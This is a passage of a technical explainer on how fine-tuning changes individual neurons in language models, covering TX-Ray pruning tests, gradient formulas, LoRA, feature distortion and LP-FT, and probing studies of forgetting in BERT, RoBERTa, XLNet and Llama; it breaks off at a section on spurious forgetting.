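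There is little evidence for either guess. Walter is also the first name of many actors and film characters, and a list of words doesn't record which reviews they came from. There is also little evidence that the neurons are specialised. The output of an LSTM unit can't exceed 1, so a total of 0.48 could come from a single occurrence of "archer". The "walter" neuron must have been the most active on at least five of the 400,000 tokens, which is still very few. A neuron recorded only a handful of times will have a short list, however many other words it responds to more weakly.

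A place among the 85 also doesn't prove that a neuron learned something new. It may have entered the record only because stronger neurons dropped out. A researcher could check this for neuron 200 only by comparing its activation on "great" before and after fine-tuning, including the cases where another neuron was more active. The pruning tests below show that the 85 neurons matter for the task, but not how many acquired their role during fine-tuning.

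### Did the remaining neurons narrow?

Among the 675 shared neurons, the lists of words became 4.62% longer on average, while the lists of parts of speech became 32.83% shorter. Rethmeier and colleagues interpret a shorter list as specialisation and a longer one as a more general response. By this standard, the shared neurons became slightly more general in the words they responded to and much more specialised in the parts of speech. A single neuron can change in both ways, for instance if it responds to a noun, a verb and a preposition before fine-tuning and to five adjectives afterwards.

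Over all 1,500 neurons, the lists of words became 42.53% shorter, including the 740 neurons whose lists are now empty. We would expect about that figure if half of the lists became empty and the rest hardly changed, so it is not evidence that a typical remaining list became shorter.

Neuron 877 shows how hard it is to describe the change in a single word. Before fine-tuning, it responded to nine words, several of them connected with war, such as "army" and "general". Afterwards it responded to 15, including terms from film reviews such as "original" and "renowned". Rethmeier and colleagues chose it as an example of a low Hellinger distance, because some of its old preferences remained. They say in one place that it transferred its knowledge fairly well and in another that it shows a lack of transfer. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for further analysis, that fine-tuning specialised it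 to detect opinions about films, even though it responded to more words than before.

Neuron 47 was among the ten with the highest distances. The plot of its preferences shows only two words, "tempest" and "bible", and neither appears both before and after fine-tuning. Rethmeier and colleagues mention catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge through new training, as a possible explanation. But with lists this short, the distance can reach its maximum just because a different neuron became the most active on one or two tokens. Such neurons will tend to rank highest by Hellinger distance, so the ranking is more useful for choosing which neurons to examine than for finding where the most knowledge was lost.

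Activation also became much more concentrated. After fine-tuning, 20 neurons accounted for 83.12% of all recorded activation, whereas an equal split among the 760 neurons with preferences would have given any 20 of them 2.6%. Rethmeier and colleagues write that supervision made the network's activations sparser. This is true of the record of most active neurons, but the other neurons may have stayed as active as before.

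### Four pruning tests

Rethmeier and colleagues also removed, or pruned, four groups of neurons from the fine-tuned network and measured F1 again, because preferences alone can't show which neurons the classifier needs. They give each change relative to the original score, so a fall from 80% to 77% counts as −3.75%. The last column of the table converts the changes into test scores, assuming an original score of exactly 80%.

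| Neurons removed | Share of recorded activation | Change in training F1 | Change in test F1 | Test F1 from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 with no preferences | none | +3.65% | +2.80% | 82.2% |
| 20 least active | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0.00% | 80.0% |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% | 78.9% |
| 85 gained | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% | 76.9% |

Removing the 740 neurons with no preferences, almost half of the total, improved the network. Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that these neurons contributed noise and that the network generalises better without them. They compare the result to "lottery ticket" pruning, in which researchers find small parts of a network that can be trained to perform as well as the whole.

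The gain shows that many of the 740 neurons were still active, because removing a neuron whose activation is always zero changes nothing. The gain is weaker evidence about generalisation. If the neurons had stored peculiarities of the training reviews, removing them should have lowered the training score, but that score rose by more than the test score did. This looks more like a network that hadn't finished learning the task. Rethmeier and colleagues stopped training at a moderate score, and longer fine-tuning might have reduced these neurons' influence without removing them.

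The 20 least active neurons are the experiment's best evidence for overfitting. Without them, the network did worse on its training reviews but equally well on new ones, as we would expect if these neurons had memorised details of particular films. All 20 had a length of exactly one, like the "walter" and "archer" neurons. Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that they were too specialised, or overfitted to the training set.

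The length of the lists adds less than it seems to, because Rethmeier and colleagues selected the neurons for having the lowest total activation, and a neuron that appears in the record once or twice can hardly have a long list. It is also puzzling that training F1 fell by around three percentage points. If these neurons were about as active on their words as others were on theirs, a share of 0.004% corresponds to one token in 25,000. At 250 words per review, only about one review in a hundred would contain such a token. Weaker activations that TX-Ray didn't record could have affected more reviews, but then we would expect some effect on the test set too, and there was none.

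It is also unclear whether the 20 neurons acquired their preferences during pretraining or fine-tuning. Rethmeier and colleagues call them "supervision specific" at one point and "pretraining-exposed" at another. If a neuron already responded to a single word after pretraining, its short list can't be the result of overfitting to film reviews. Comparing these neurons' lists before and after fine-tuning would settle this.

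Removing the 20 most active neurons lowered the training score much more than the test score, which Rethmeier and colleagues again interpret as strong overfitting. But the test score also fell, so the neurons were of some use on new reviews. In their table, they describe the effect as reduced generalisation, while in the text they say that removing such neurons can help preserve generalisation. The test can't show whether a neuron carries both a general rule and some memorised details, or whether the network just depends more on its strongest neurons for the reviews it fitted most closely.

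More surprisingly, the network lost only 1.43% of its test F1 without the 20 neurons, even though they accounted for 83.12% of recorded activation. One reason could be that the classifier uses only the activations at the end of a review, so a neuron that is very active in the middle matters only if it affects what remains in the LSTM's memory at the end. Other neurons may also have duplicated the information. In either case, a neuron's total activation is a poor measure of how much the classification depends on it.

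Removing the 85 gained neurons did the most damage on the test set, and about as much on the training set, so what they contributed was also useful on new films. The group includes the "walter" and "archer" neurons, which Rethmeier and colleagues present as highly specialised, but its useful members may well be broader ones such as neuron 200. A neuron first recorded after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily a sign of overfitting, and the four tests suggest the opposite.

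Rethmeier and colleagues explain the damage by suggesting that other neurons partly duplicate knowledge from pretraining, but not what the network learned from the labels. They didn't test this directly, and the difference in group size is a simpler explanation. On average, test F1 fell by about 0.05% for each gained neuron removed and 0.07% for each of the 20 most active neurons. These averages are crude because the effects of removing neurons don't simply add up, but they give no reason to think that a gained neuron mattered more than a very active one.

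### The missing controls

Rethmeier and colleagues removed groups of 740, 20, 20 and 85 neurons but reported no test with randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, so we can't tell how much the effects depended on which neurons were removed. Training scores fell by 3.79% without the 20 least active neurons and by 3.71% without the 85 gained ones, although the second group had over 700 times as much recorded activation. Perhaps removing almost any group of neurons lowers the training score by about this much.

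A random control would also reveal a problem with F1. Removing neurons can raise it by shifting the classifier's output towards one label, without changing how well the classifier tells good reviews from bad ones. If F1 is calculated for the positive label, a classifier that calls every review in this dataset positive has an F1 of 67%, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. Some of the gain from removing 740 neurons could come from such a shift, and reporting accuracy alongside F1 would help to rule this out.

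Each result is also a single number from one network. With another random seed, different neurons would become the most active, and changes of 3% or 4% might be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. The exact zero for the 20 least active neurons would be much more convincing if it held across several runs.

The experiment covers one small LSTM rather than a transformer, one task with two labels, and preferences for single words. An LSTM's activation on a word also depends on the words before it, so a neuron with "great" at the top of its list may be responding partly to those earlier words.

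The researchers were cautious about the pruning results. In a December 2020 talk, *Learning, evaluating and explaining (XAI) transferable text representations from grumpy Big Small Data*, Rethmeier, Augenstein and Saxena describe pruning as "forced forgetting" and expect it to damage generalisation beyond the test set. A network without its 740 avoided neurons may do better on film reviews but worse on other kinds of text, including the Wikipedia articles it was first trained on. They also ask whether pruning helps only when a network has more neurons than its task requires.

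Their doubts drew on a translation experiment in Saxena (2024), *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, a master's thesis completed in 2020. Saxena trained a network first to reproduce English sentences and then to translate them into German, French and Spanish in turn, using only 40,000 sentence pairs. Saxena removed neurons that were never active or had stopped being active, and in separate tests removed the most and the least active 1%, 5% and 10%. Pruning made the translations worse, did not improve generalisation, and caused the network to forget more of what it had learned earlier. The translation network probably had far fewer neurons to spare than the film classifier, because it had to choose among thousands of words rather than between two labels.

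## Why does fine-tuning change some neurons and leave others alone?

How much a neuron's weights change on one training example depends on the neuron's input, how active it was, and whether its output contributed to the error. All three appear in the formula for the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights.

### The gradient of one neuron

As before, x is the vector that enters an MLP block at one token position, and neuron i has input weights wᵢ, output weights vᵢ and activation hᵢ = f(wᵢ · x). Let d be the error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the block's output at that position. A positive entry in d means that raising this coordinate of the output would raise the loss. The chain rule then gives

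gradient for wᵢ = (vᵢ · d) f′(wᵢ · x) x

gradient for vᵢ = hᵢ d

The optimiser multiplies each gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. For ReLU, the slope f′ is 1 when wᵢ · x is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Suppose a block has two coordinates, its input is x = (1, 2), and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output is d = (0.2, −0.3). A neuron with input weights w = (1, 0.5) and output weights v = (1, −1) has an activation of 2. Changing that activation affects the loss, since v · d = 0.5, so the gradient for the input weights is 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1.0). With a step size of 0.1, the input weights become (0.95, 0.4), and the activation on x falls from 2 to 1.75. The gradient for the output weights is 2 × (0.2, −0.3) = (0.4, −0.6).

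A second neuron with w = (−1, 0.2) has w · x = −0.6. Its activation and slope are both 0, so this token changes none of its weights, whatever its output weights are. A third neuron has the same input weights as the first but v = (3, 2), so v · d = 0 and its input weights don't change. Its output weights still do, so it will respond to the same inputs as before but add something different to the residual stream.

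A ReLU neuron's weights change only when it is active, and its input weights change only if its output also affects the error. Smoother activation functions can allow small updates where ReLU would allow none. With Swish, the second neuron would have an activation of about −0.21 and a slope of about 0.22, so it would receive a small update. A gated neuron's weights barely change when gᵢ · x is strongly negative, because the gate and its slope are both close to zero.

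### What the error signal contains

A neuron's gradient on a training text is the sum of its gradients at every token position. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "imprint and shift". The input weights gain or lose copies of the vectors that reached the block (the imprint), and the output weights move towards the desired answer (the shift).

The shift comes from the error signal, which at the top of the network is a weighted sum of token vectors. The correct token's vector has weight p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Subtracting the gradient therefore adds some of that vector to the output weights of active neurons. The weight is −0.9 when p is 0.1 but only −0.01 when p is 0.99, so text that the model already predicts well changes its neurons very little.

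Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B with 100 prompts, each paired with a new answer for the model to learn. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and the new answer "Paris", the imprint corresponded to the word "team" and the shift to "Paris". Most tokens in a prompt contributed almost nothing to the updates. In the largest GPT-2, the big updates came from the subject's name in the first layers and from the last token about a quarter to halfway up the network. So a neuron can be active throughout a text but get nearly all of its update from one or two tokens.

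### Side effects on other text

The first neuron also responds to inputs that were not in the training example. For any other input x′, one step changes w · x′ by

−(step size) × (v · d) × f′(w · x) × (x · x′)

and only the last factor depends on x′. Suppose x′ = (2, 0) comes from a text that has nothing to do with the task. Its dot product with x is 2, so the neuron's activation on it falls from 2 to 1.9. The model has learned something about film reviews, say, and now responds a little differently to a text on tax law. Only inputs at right angles to x, such as (2, −1), escape entirely.

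This protection depends on the optimiser. Katz and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update. Early in fine-tuning, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient, according to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). In the example, each input weight would then fall by 0.1.

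| Input | Activation before | After a plain gradient step | After a sign-only step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training example | 2 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| (2, 0), unrelated text | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| (2, −1), at right angles to the example | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Sign-only steps also affect the input at right angles. They move a neuron with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient, so Adam will tend to spread changes over more neurons than the formula suggests. A neuron with a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move in a sign-only step, but full Adam also averages over earlier steps, so a neuron can keep moving for a while on texts that don't activate it.

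The dot product x · x′ measures how similar two vectors are inside the network, which may differ from how similar the texts seem to a reader. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a modern language model on single examples and measured how its other outputs changed. An example's influence on other texts did not decrease with their distance from it in meaning, as we would expect it to. These side effects may be fairly consistent during training, since *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one training input on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

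### How LoRA changes a neuron from below

When a developer applies LoRA only to the attention blocks, a neuron's inputs change but its weights don't. Suppose a neuron has weights w = (1, 0.5), and its input is (2, 0) for "war" and (0, 1) for "great". Its activations are 2 and 0.5, so it activates more strongly for "war".

Now LoRA adds BA to a matrix in the attention block below, with rank 1, B = (1, 1) as a column and A = (−1, 1) as a row. Let u be the vector that this matrix multiplies, and suppose it is (1, 0) for "war" and (0, 1) for "great". Leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply between blocks, the addition contributes B(A · u) to the neuron's input:

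| Word | A · u | Input before | Input after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | −1 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| great | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |

The neuron now activates more strongly on "great" than on the other word. LoRA changes w · x by (w · B)(A · u), and w · B differs between neurons, so LoRA affects some neurons much more than others. A neuron in the same block with w = (1, −1) has w · B = 0, so its activations on both words don't change.

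Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The vectors passed to the classifier moved by a distance of 10.6, compared with 4.6 when they trained the classifier first and then applied LoRA. These vectors are layer outputs rather than MLP neurons, but the result suggests that the state of the output layer affects how much the layers below it change.

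### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical basis for training the output layer first. They analysed a network with two linear layers, where the first computes features of the input and the second combines them into a prediction. The pretrained features are good, but the output layer is new and starts with random or zero weights.

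A single linear neuron can show the problem. Suppose the input (1, 0) represents praise in a film review, (0, 1) represents praise in a restaurant review, and the correct output for both is 1. After pretraining, the neuron has input weights (1, 1), so it responds equally to both kinds of praise. Its new output weight starts at 0, and the developer fine-tunes only on film reviews. If both layers learn at the same rate in very small steps, training ends with input weights of about (1.27, 1) and an output weight of about 0.79. The neuron then predicts 1.27 × 0.79 ≈ 1 for film reviews but only 0.79 for restaurant reviews.

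The first input weight grew because the output weight was wrong at the start, and fine-tuning corrected the error by changing both layers. The second input weight never changed, because the second input was zero in every training example. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The neuron's activation on restaurant reviews is the same before and after fine-tuning, even though the model now gets these reviews wrong.

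The remedy is to freeze the neuron and train the output weight first. In the example, this brings the weight to 1, so both predictions are correct, the error signal is zero, and further fine-tuning changes nothing. Training only the output layer is called linear probing, and the two-stage method is called linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT).

Kumar and colleagues then tested the theory on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. For example, they tested a classifier on photographs after training it on sketches.

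| Method | Accuracy on images like the training set | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on eight of the ten test sets. The other two closely resembled the training images. Fine-tuning still did worse with early stopping, reaching 61.3% compared with 67.1% for linear probing, even when the researchers used images unlike the training set to choose when to stop.

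The internal measurements support the theory less clearly. On one dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar kinds move more, but in its simple model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data don't change at all. In a real network, most inputs share something with the training set. The measurements support the prediction about LP-FT much more clearly, as features moved only 0.0011 for familiar kinds and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones.

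Tomihari and Sato found the same pattern in RoBERTa, where LP-FT changed the features less than full fine-tuning did. They offer a second reason, which is that linear probing makes the output layer's weights much larger, with a norm of 31.0 instead of 0.78 on the sentence task. Large output weights turn a small change in the features into a large change in the prediction, so the features don't have to change much. Their derivation covers a single pass through the training data and assumes that the network responds almost linearly to changes in its weights.

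### A spare neuron and two learning rates

Kumar and colleagues prove that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) avoids distorting the pretrained features only when those features are perfect. If the task needs a feature the model lacks, at least one neuron has to change. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study how a network can learn the missing feature without damaging the others.

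In this setting, the correct answer is the sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons. After pretraining, the network has m of them exactly, plus a spare neuron whose input weights are tiny and point in a random direction. During fine-tuning, the output weights learn much faster than the input weights. In the theory they learn infinitely faster, so they are always the best possible output weights for the current features.

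This makes the spare neuron change first. Its activations are tiny, so its best output weight is large, and by the gradient formula a large output weight means a large gradient for the input weights. A change of a given size also turns a short weight vector more than a long one. Together, these effects make a neuron's turning speed proportional to 1/‖w‖². All else being equal, a neuron whose weight vector has length 0.001 turns a million times as fast as one of length 1. As the length of the spare neuron's weight vector approaches zero, the turning of the other neurons becomes negligible by comparison.

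The theorem assumes that the inputs are random vectors with d independent Gaussian coordinates and the m + 1 features are at right angles to each other and have equal length. It also requires m to be large enough, d to be at least a constant times m², and the number of training examples to be at least a constant times d. Then, with high probability, the spare neuron converges exponentially fast to the missing feature after an initial delay proportional to m. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take on the order of m × d examples. Without the condition on m², the spare neuron could start too close to the old features and get stuck in a wrong solution.

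Boursier and Flammarion also ran simulations with 4,000 examples, 500 coordinates and 20 known features. This time the features were random and not exactly at right angles to each other. For the two-timescale method, they set the output layer's learning rate 1,000 times higher than the hidden layer's. They compared this method with full fine-tuning, linear probing, LP-FT and L2-SP, which adds a penalty for moving weights away from their pretrained values.

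| Method | Known features | Missing feature | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Distorted | Not reliably learned | Rises as the network overfits |
| Linear probing | Unchanged | Cannot be learned | Levels off early |
| LP-FT | Distorted later | Partly learned, late | Low at first, then rises |
| L2-SP | Little distortion | Learned | Low, but takes longer |
| Two-timescale | Almost no distortion | Learned | Low, but takes longer |

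Every method except linear probing reached almost zero error on the training examples, so training error couldn't show which networks had kept their old features. LP-FT performed best after 160 passes through the data, before it had learned the missing feature. Its first stage had adjusted the output weights to make up for the missing feature, and its second stage had to readjust them, which distorted the other neurons. L2-SP's good result needs some caution because it came from penalising changes to the hidden layer only. Penalising changes to all weights worked much worse.

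Each neuron in these simulations was also distorted only slightly. After full fine-tuning, a neuron's weights differed from the original feature by an angle of less than five degrees (a cosine similarity of about 99.7%), and this was enough to harm the predictions. A neuron's list of preferred words would probably look the same after such a change, so many neurons that seem untouched can together account for a loss of performance.

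### From two layers to a language model

The gradient formula holds for an ungated MLP neuron in a transformer of any depth, since the layers above affect it only through d. The theories of distortion and spare neurons depend on much more specific assumptions. Each block of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons that read a vector with 1,024 coordinates, so at most 1,024 of them could be at right angles to each other. Even if the unspecified constant in the condition on m² were only 1, the theorem would cover at most about 32 known features.

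Boursier and Flammarion relaxed some of these assumptions in another simulation. They actually pretrained a network of 100 neurons, then fine-tuned it on a task that needed ten of its 20 features and one new one. The two-timescale method and L2-SP again learned the new feature with little distortion, but they needed 8,000 examples and more training. The simulation still used a two-layer network and artificial data.

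The TX-Ray experiment also differs from supervised fine-tuning of a chat model because it added a new classifier to a pretrained LSTM, so distortion may explain some of the large changes that Rethmeier and colleagues recorded. A chat model normally keeps its pretrained output matrix, which already assigns sensible probabilities to most tokens of a reply. Malladi and colleagues studied a similar case by turning classification into a fill-in-the-blank task, in which the model completes "It was" with "great" or "terrible". With a suitable prompt, the error can be small from the start, whereas a randomly initialised output layer starts with a large error however good the features are.

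A linear approximation around the pretrained weights described this kind of fine-tuning well in many of the 14 language tasks tested. In those cases, the model mostly uses existing features in new ways, so we would expect few neurons to acquire new preferences. But the approximation can't describe a neuron that starts responding to a feature the pretrained model lacked.

Whether fine-tuning changes a neuron or leaves it alone may also depend on choices made before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which each hidden unit reads a single input coordinate. Depending on the size of the initial weights and how that size differed between layers, the network reused its pretrained features unchanged, reused and refined them, or did not use them during fine-tuning. Smaller initial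 weights in the earlier layer allowed it to both reuse and refine its features. The same settings affected generalisation in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but the researchers did not test language models.

If the spare-neuron theory holds for language models, neurons with short input weights and little activity before fine-tuning should be the most likely to acquire new preferences, provided the task requires something the model hasn't already learned. A simple first test would compare each neuron's weight length in the base model with its Hellinger distance after fine-tuning. Neurons that start with an empty preference distribution would have to be counted separately.

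## Does fine-tuning erase earlier knowledge or move it?

A model that does worse on an old task after fine-tuning may have lost the knowledge it needs, or it may still have that knowledge but no longer use it. In 2021, Durrani and colleagues published some of the earliest neuron-level evidence on transformers. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three transformers of the same size, on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. One task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. They used probes before and after fine-tuning to predict each word's part of speech, the kind of phrase it belongs to (its chunk) and a label for its meaning (its semantic tag).

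### Top and bottom neurons

Durrani and colleagues ranked each model's 9,984 neurons (here, the coordinates of the layers' outputs) by their weights in the probe. They then measured how well a probe predicts parts of speech from only the top 5%, about 500 neurons, and from only the bottom 5%. They ranked the neurons separately for each fine-tuned model, so the groups can contain different neurons before and after fine-tuning.

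| Fine-tuning task | BERT top | BERT bottom | RoBERTa top | RoBERTa bottom | XLNet top | XLNet bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Sentiment | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 60.4% | 95.0% | 35.2% |
| Question answering | 96.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 84.3% | 94.7% | 10.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 95.9% | 94.6% | 95.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% | 88.1% |

Before fine-tuning, even the 500 worst neurons in all three models predicted parts of speech with over 91% accuracy, so the models stored this information redundantly. After sentiment training, the top neurons of RoBERTa and XLNet predicted parts of speech almost as well as before, which means the information was still in the network, but most of the redundant copies were gone. Chunks and semantic tags followed the same pattern. In RoBERTa, the bottom neurons' accuracy fell from 92.5% to 60.7% for chunks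 and from 90.7% to 60.7% for semantic tags.

A probe can do well on parts of speech by recognising the word alone, because most words are usually the same part of speech. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) gave a probe only BERT's initial word vectors, which contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, and it reached an F1 score of 88.5%. Durrani and colleagues used different test data and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but their 60.4% is far lower. The bottom neurons of the sentiment model seem to carry little information even about which word they are processing.

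### Did the information move to lower layers?

In RoBERTa and XLNet, the top-ranked neurons were in lower layers after fine-tuning than before. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves knowledge of grammar to the lower layers and reserves the higher layers for the task.

After fine-tuning, the best neurons for a linguistic property can appear to relocate to lower layers even if those layers haven't changed. If layers 3 and 10 both encode parts of speech and fine-tuning overwrites layer 10, a probe will find its best neurons in layer 3. If the information had moved, probes on the lower layers should have become more accurate. When Durrani and colleagues probed each layer separately, the fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models didn't match the pretrained accuracy at any layer. The gap was less than 2% in the lower layers, but accuracy began to fall at around layer 5, eventually by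 more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. These results suggest that the upper layers lost information that the lower layers kept, and there is little sign that the lower layers gained any.

Durrani and colleagues also removed either the top six or the bottom six layers. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.4% with all layers, 84.4% without the top six and 61.6% without the bottom six. BERT's figures were 84.0%, 81.2% and 78.4%. They attribute RoBERTa's larger drop to losing its knowledge of grammar. However, the lower layers do much more than encode grammar, and removing them removes those other functions too.

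### Little forgetting in BERT

Merchant and colleagues had studied BERT a year earlier and found no catastrophic forgetting. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, finding answers in a passage, and parsing sentences, and probed each model for eight linguistic properties. F1 fell in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by at most 2.9 percentage points. Separate fine-tuning runs differed by about 0.7 points. The losses are too consistent to be chance alone, but they are far smaller than those in RoBERTa and XLNet.

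The two experiments don't conflict, because Durrani and colleagues also found that BERT kept its knowledge of grammar up to layer 9. They suggest that BERT's neurons overlap more in what they encode, so more copies of the same information can survive fine-tuning. They compared only one pretrained model of each type, so the difference could also come from the training data or the pretraining objective.

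Merchant and colleagues also compared the models without a probe. They calculated how similar each pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens was in the original BERT and in the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean the tokens kept their arrangement relative to one another. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer, and most of the change was in the layers above. Fine-tuning on sentence parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards. The fine-tuned models stayed much closer to the original on ordinary Wikipedia sentences than on text from their own task. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, similarly found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

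But other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often rely on shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues therefore suggest that the fine-tuned BERT may still encode grammar without using it in its predictions.

### What a probe can't distinguish

A probe learns its own way of extracting information from the activations, so its accuracy can stay at 95% whether or not the model uses that information to make predictions.

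A fall in a probe's accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't detect. Suppose neuron 1's activation is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. After fine-tuning, neuron 2's activation is +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, and neuron 1's sign is reversed in negative reviews. The product of the two activations is still +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. But a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of the activations to a threshold, so it can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations of word type and sentiment.

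Fine-tuning may also move information from one token to another. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using a classifier that reads the first token's vector. They then used a probe to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper layers, fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy by 4.7 points when it read the first token, but by only 1.5 points when it read the average over all tokens. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from information the model already had at other tokens. In RoBERTa, sentiment training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for the first token and 4.9 points for the average, so movement between tokens explains at most part of that loss.

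The model receives the words of a sentence as input, but a fact such as the capital of Australia is stored in its weights and appears in the activations only if the model retrieves it. If a probe fails to find the fact, the model may have lost it, or the prompt may no longer trigger its retrieval.

An apparent loss can therefore have at least four explanations, and each calls for different evidence.

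| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is gone | Probes fail at every layer and token, and neither new prompts nor retraining on other examples brings the information back |
| It is present but unused | A probe still reads it, but altering the neurons that carry it no longer changes the output as it did before fine-tuning |
| It has moved | Probe accuracy falls at one layer, token or group of neurons and rises at another |
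| It is less duplicated | The best neurons predict the property as well as before, while the others do worse |

The explanations can also be true together. In RoBERTa after sentiment training, information about grammar is clearly less duplicated, and the sentiment classifier may also have stopped using it. The first explanation, erasure, is the hardest to establish, because a better probe or another prompt might find knowledge that earlier ones missed.

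### More fine-tuning data, fewer correct answers

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, studied factual knowledge in five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They tested how well each pretrained model knew a fact by having it complete 21 differently worded sentences ten times each. They sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never completed correctly to those it completed correctly more than 75% of the time. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on questions from each group and tested every copy on questions from all five groups, weighted equally.

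The Llama 3 models did best after only 240 training questions. When Llama 3 8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, its accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 questions than with 240. The paper's headline figure of up to 14% comes from a comparison in which both the number of questions and the type of fact differed, with 1,920 questions about unknown facts against 240 about partly known ones.

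Accuracy also depended on which facts were used for training. With 1,920 questions, training on unknown facts gave an accuracy 12 points lower than training on facts the model got right 25% to 50% of the time. Even on facts the pretrained model had learned very well, the copy trained on unknown facts answered only 83.5% correctly, compared with 93.2% for the copy trained on well-known facts.

### Undoing part of the update

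Ye and colleagues then reset some of the fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values. They ranked each weight by its relative change

r = |s − p| / |p|

where p is its value before fine-tuning and s its value after, and started with the largest. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on the same topics as in training, after fine-tuning on 1,920 questions.

| Share of weights reset | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on facts known 25–50% of the time | Trained on well-known facts |
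|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 49.9% | 61.1% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Resetting 20% of the weights improved every model in the table and undid over 90% of the total relative change. On this basis, Ye and colleagues write that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary for improving the model's knowledge. But even a tiny change to a weight near zero can be a large relative change. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of 0.1, although it moved 50 times as far. The 90% is therefore a share of the total relative change, not of the number of weights or the distance they moved.

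Some of these updates may have stored a few new facts. When Ye and colleagues tested the models on their training questions, resetting 20% of the weights raised accuracy from 83.4% to 89.1% for the partly known facts but lowered it from 16.6% to 15.2% for the unknown ones.

There is also little sign that MLP neurons played a special part. MLP blocks contained about 81% of the updates that Ye and colleagues call redundant, but they also contain about 81% of the weights in the model's layers. Layer depth mattered more. In the model trained on unknown facts, resetting the first four layers lowered accuracy from about 55% to 10%, while resetting any four consecutive middle layers made almost no difference. In BERT, by contrast, fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers.

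These results don't necessarily show that the fine-tuned model still had the facts it got wrong, because resetting a weight could copy the missing fact back in from the pretrained model. The collapse at 60% is more informative. By then the most changed weights are back at their old values and the rest have changed relatively little, so the network is close to one that knew the facts. It has probably lost the ability to answer in the required question-and-answer format. A model can therefore score near zero even if it still has the facts.

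### Spurious forgetting

Retraining is a stronger test if the retraining examples don't contain the facts being tested. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. Inventing the people let them control exactly what the model had seen. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people.

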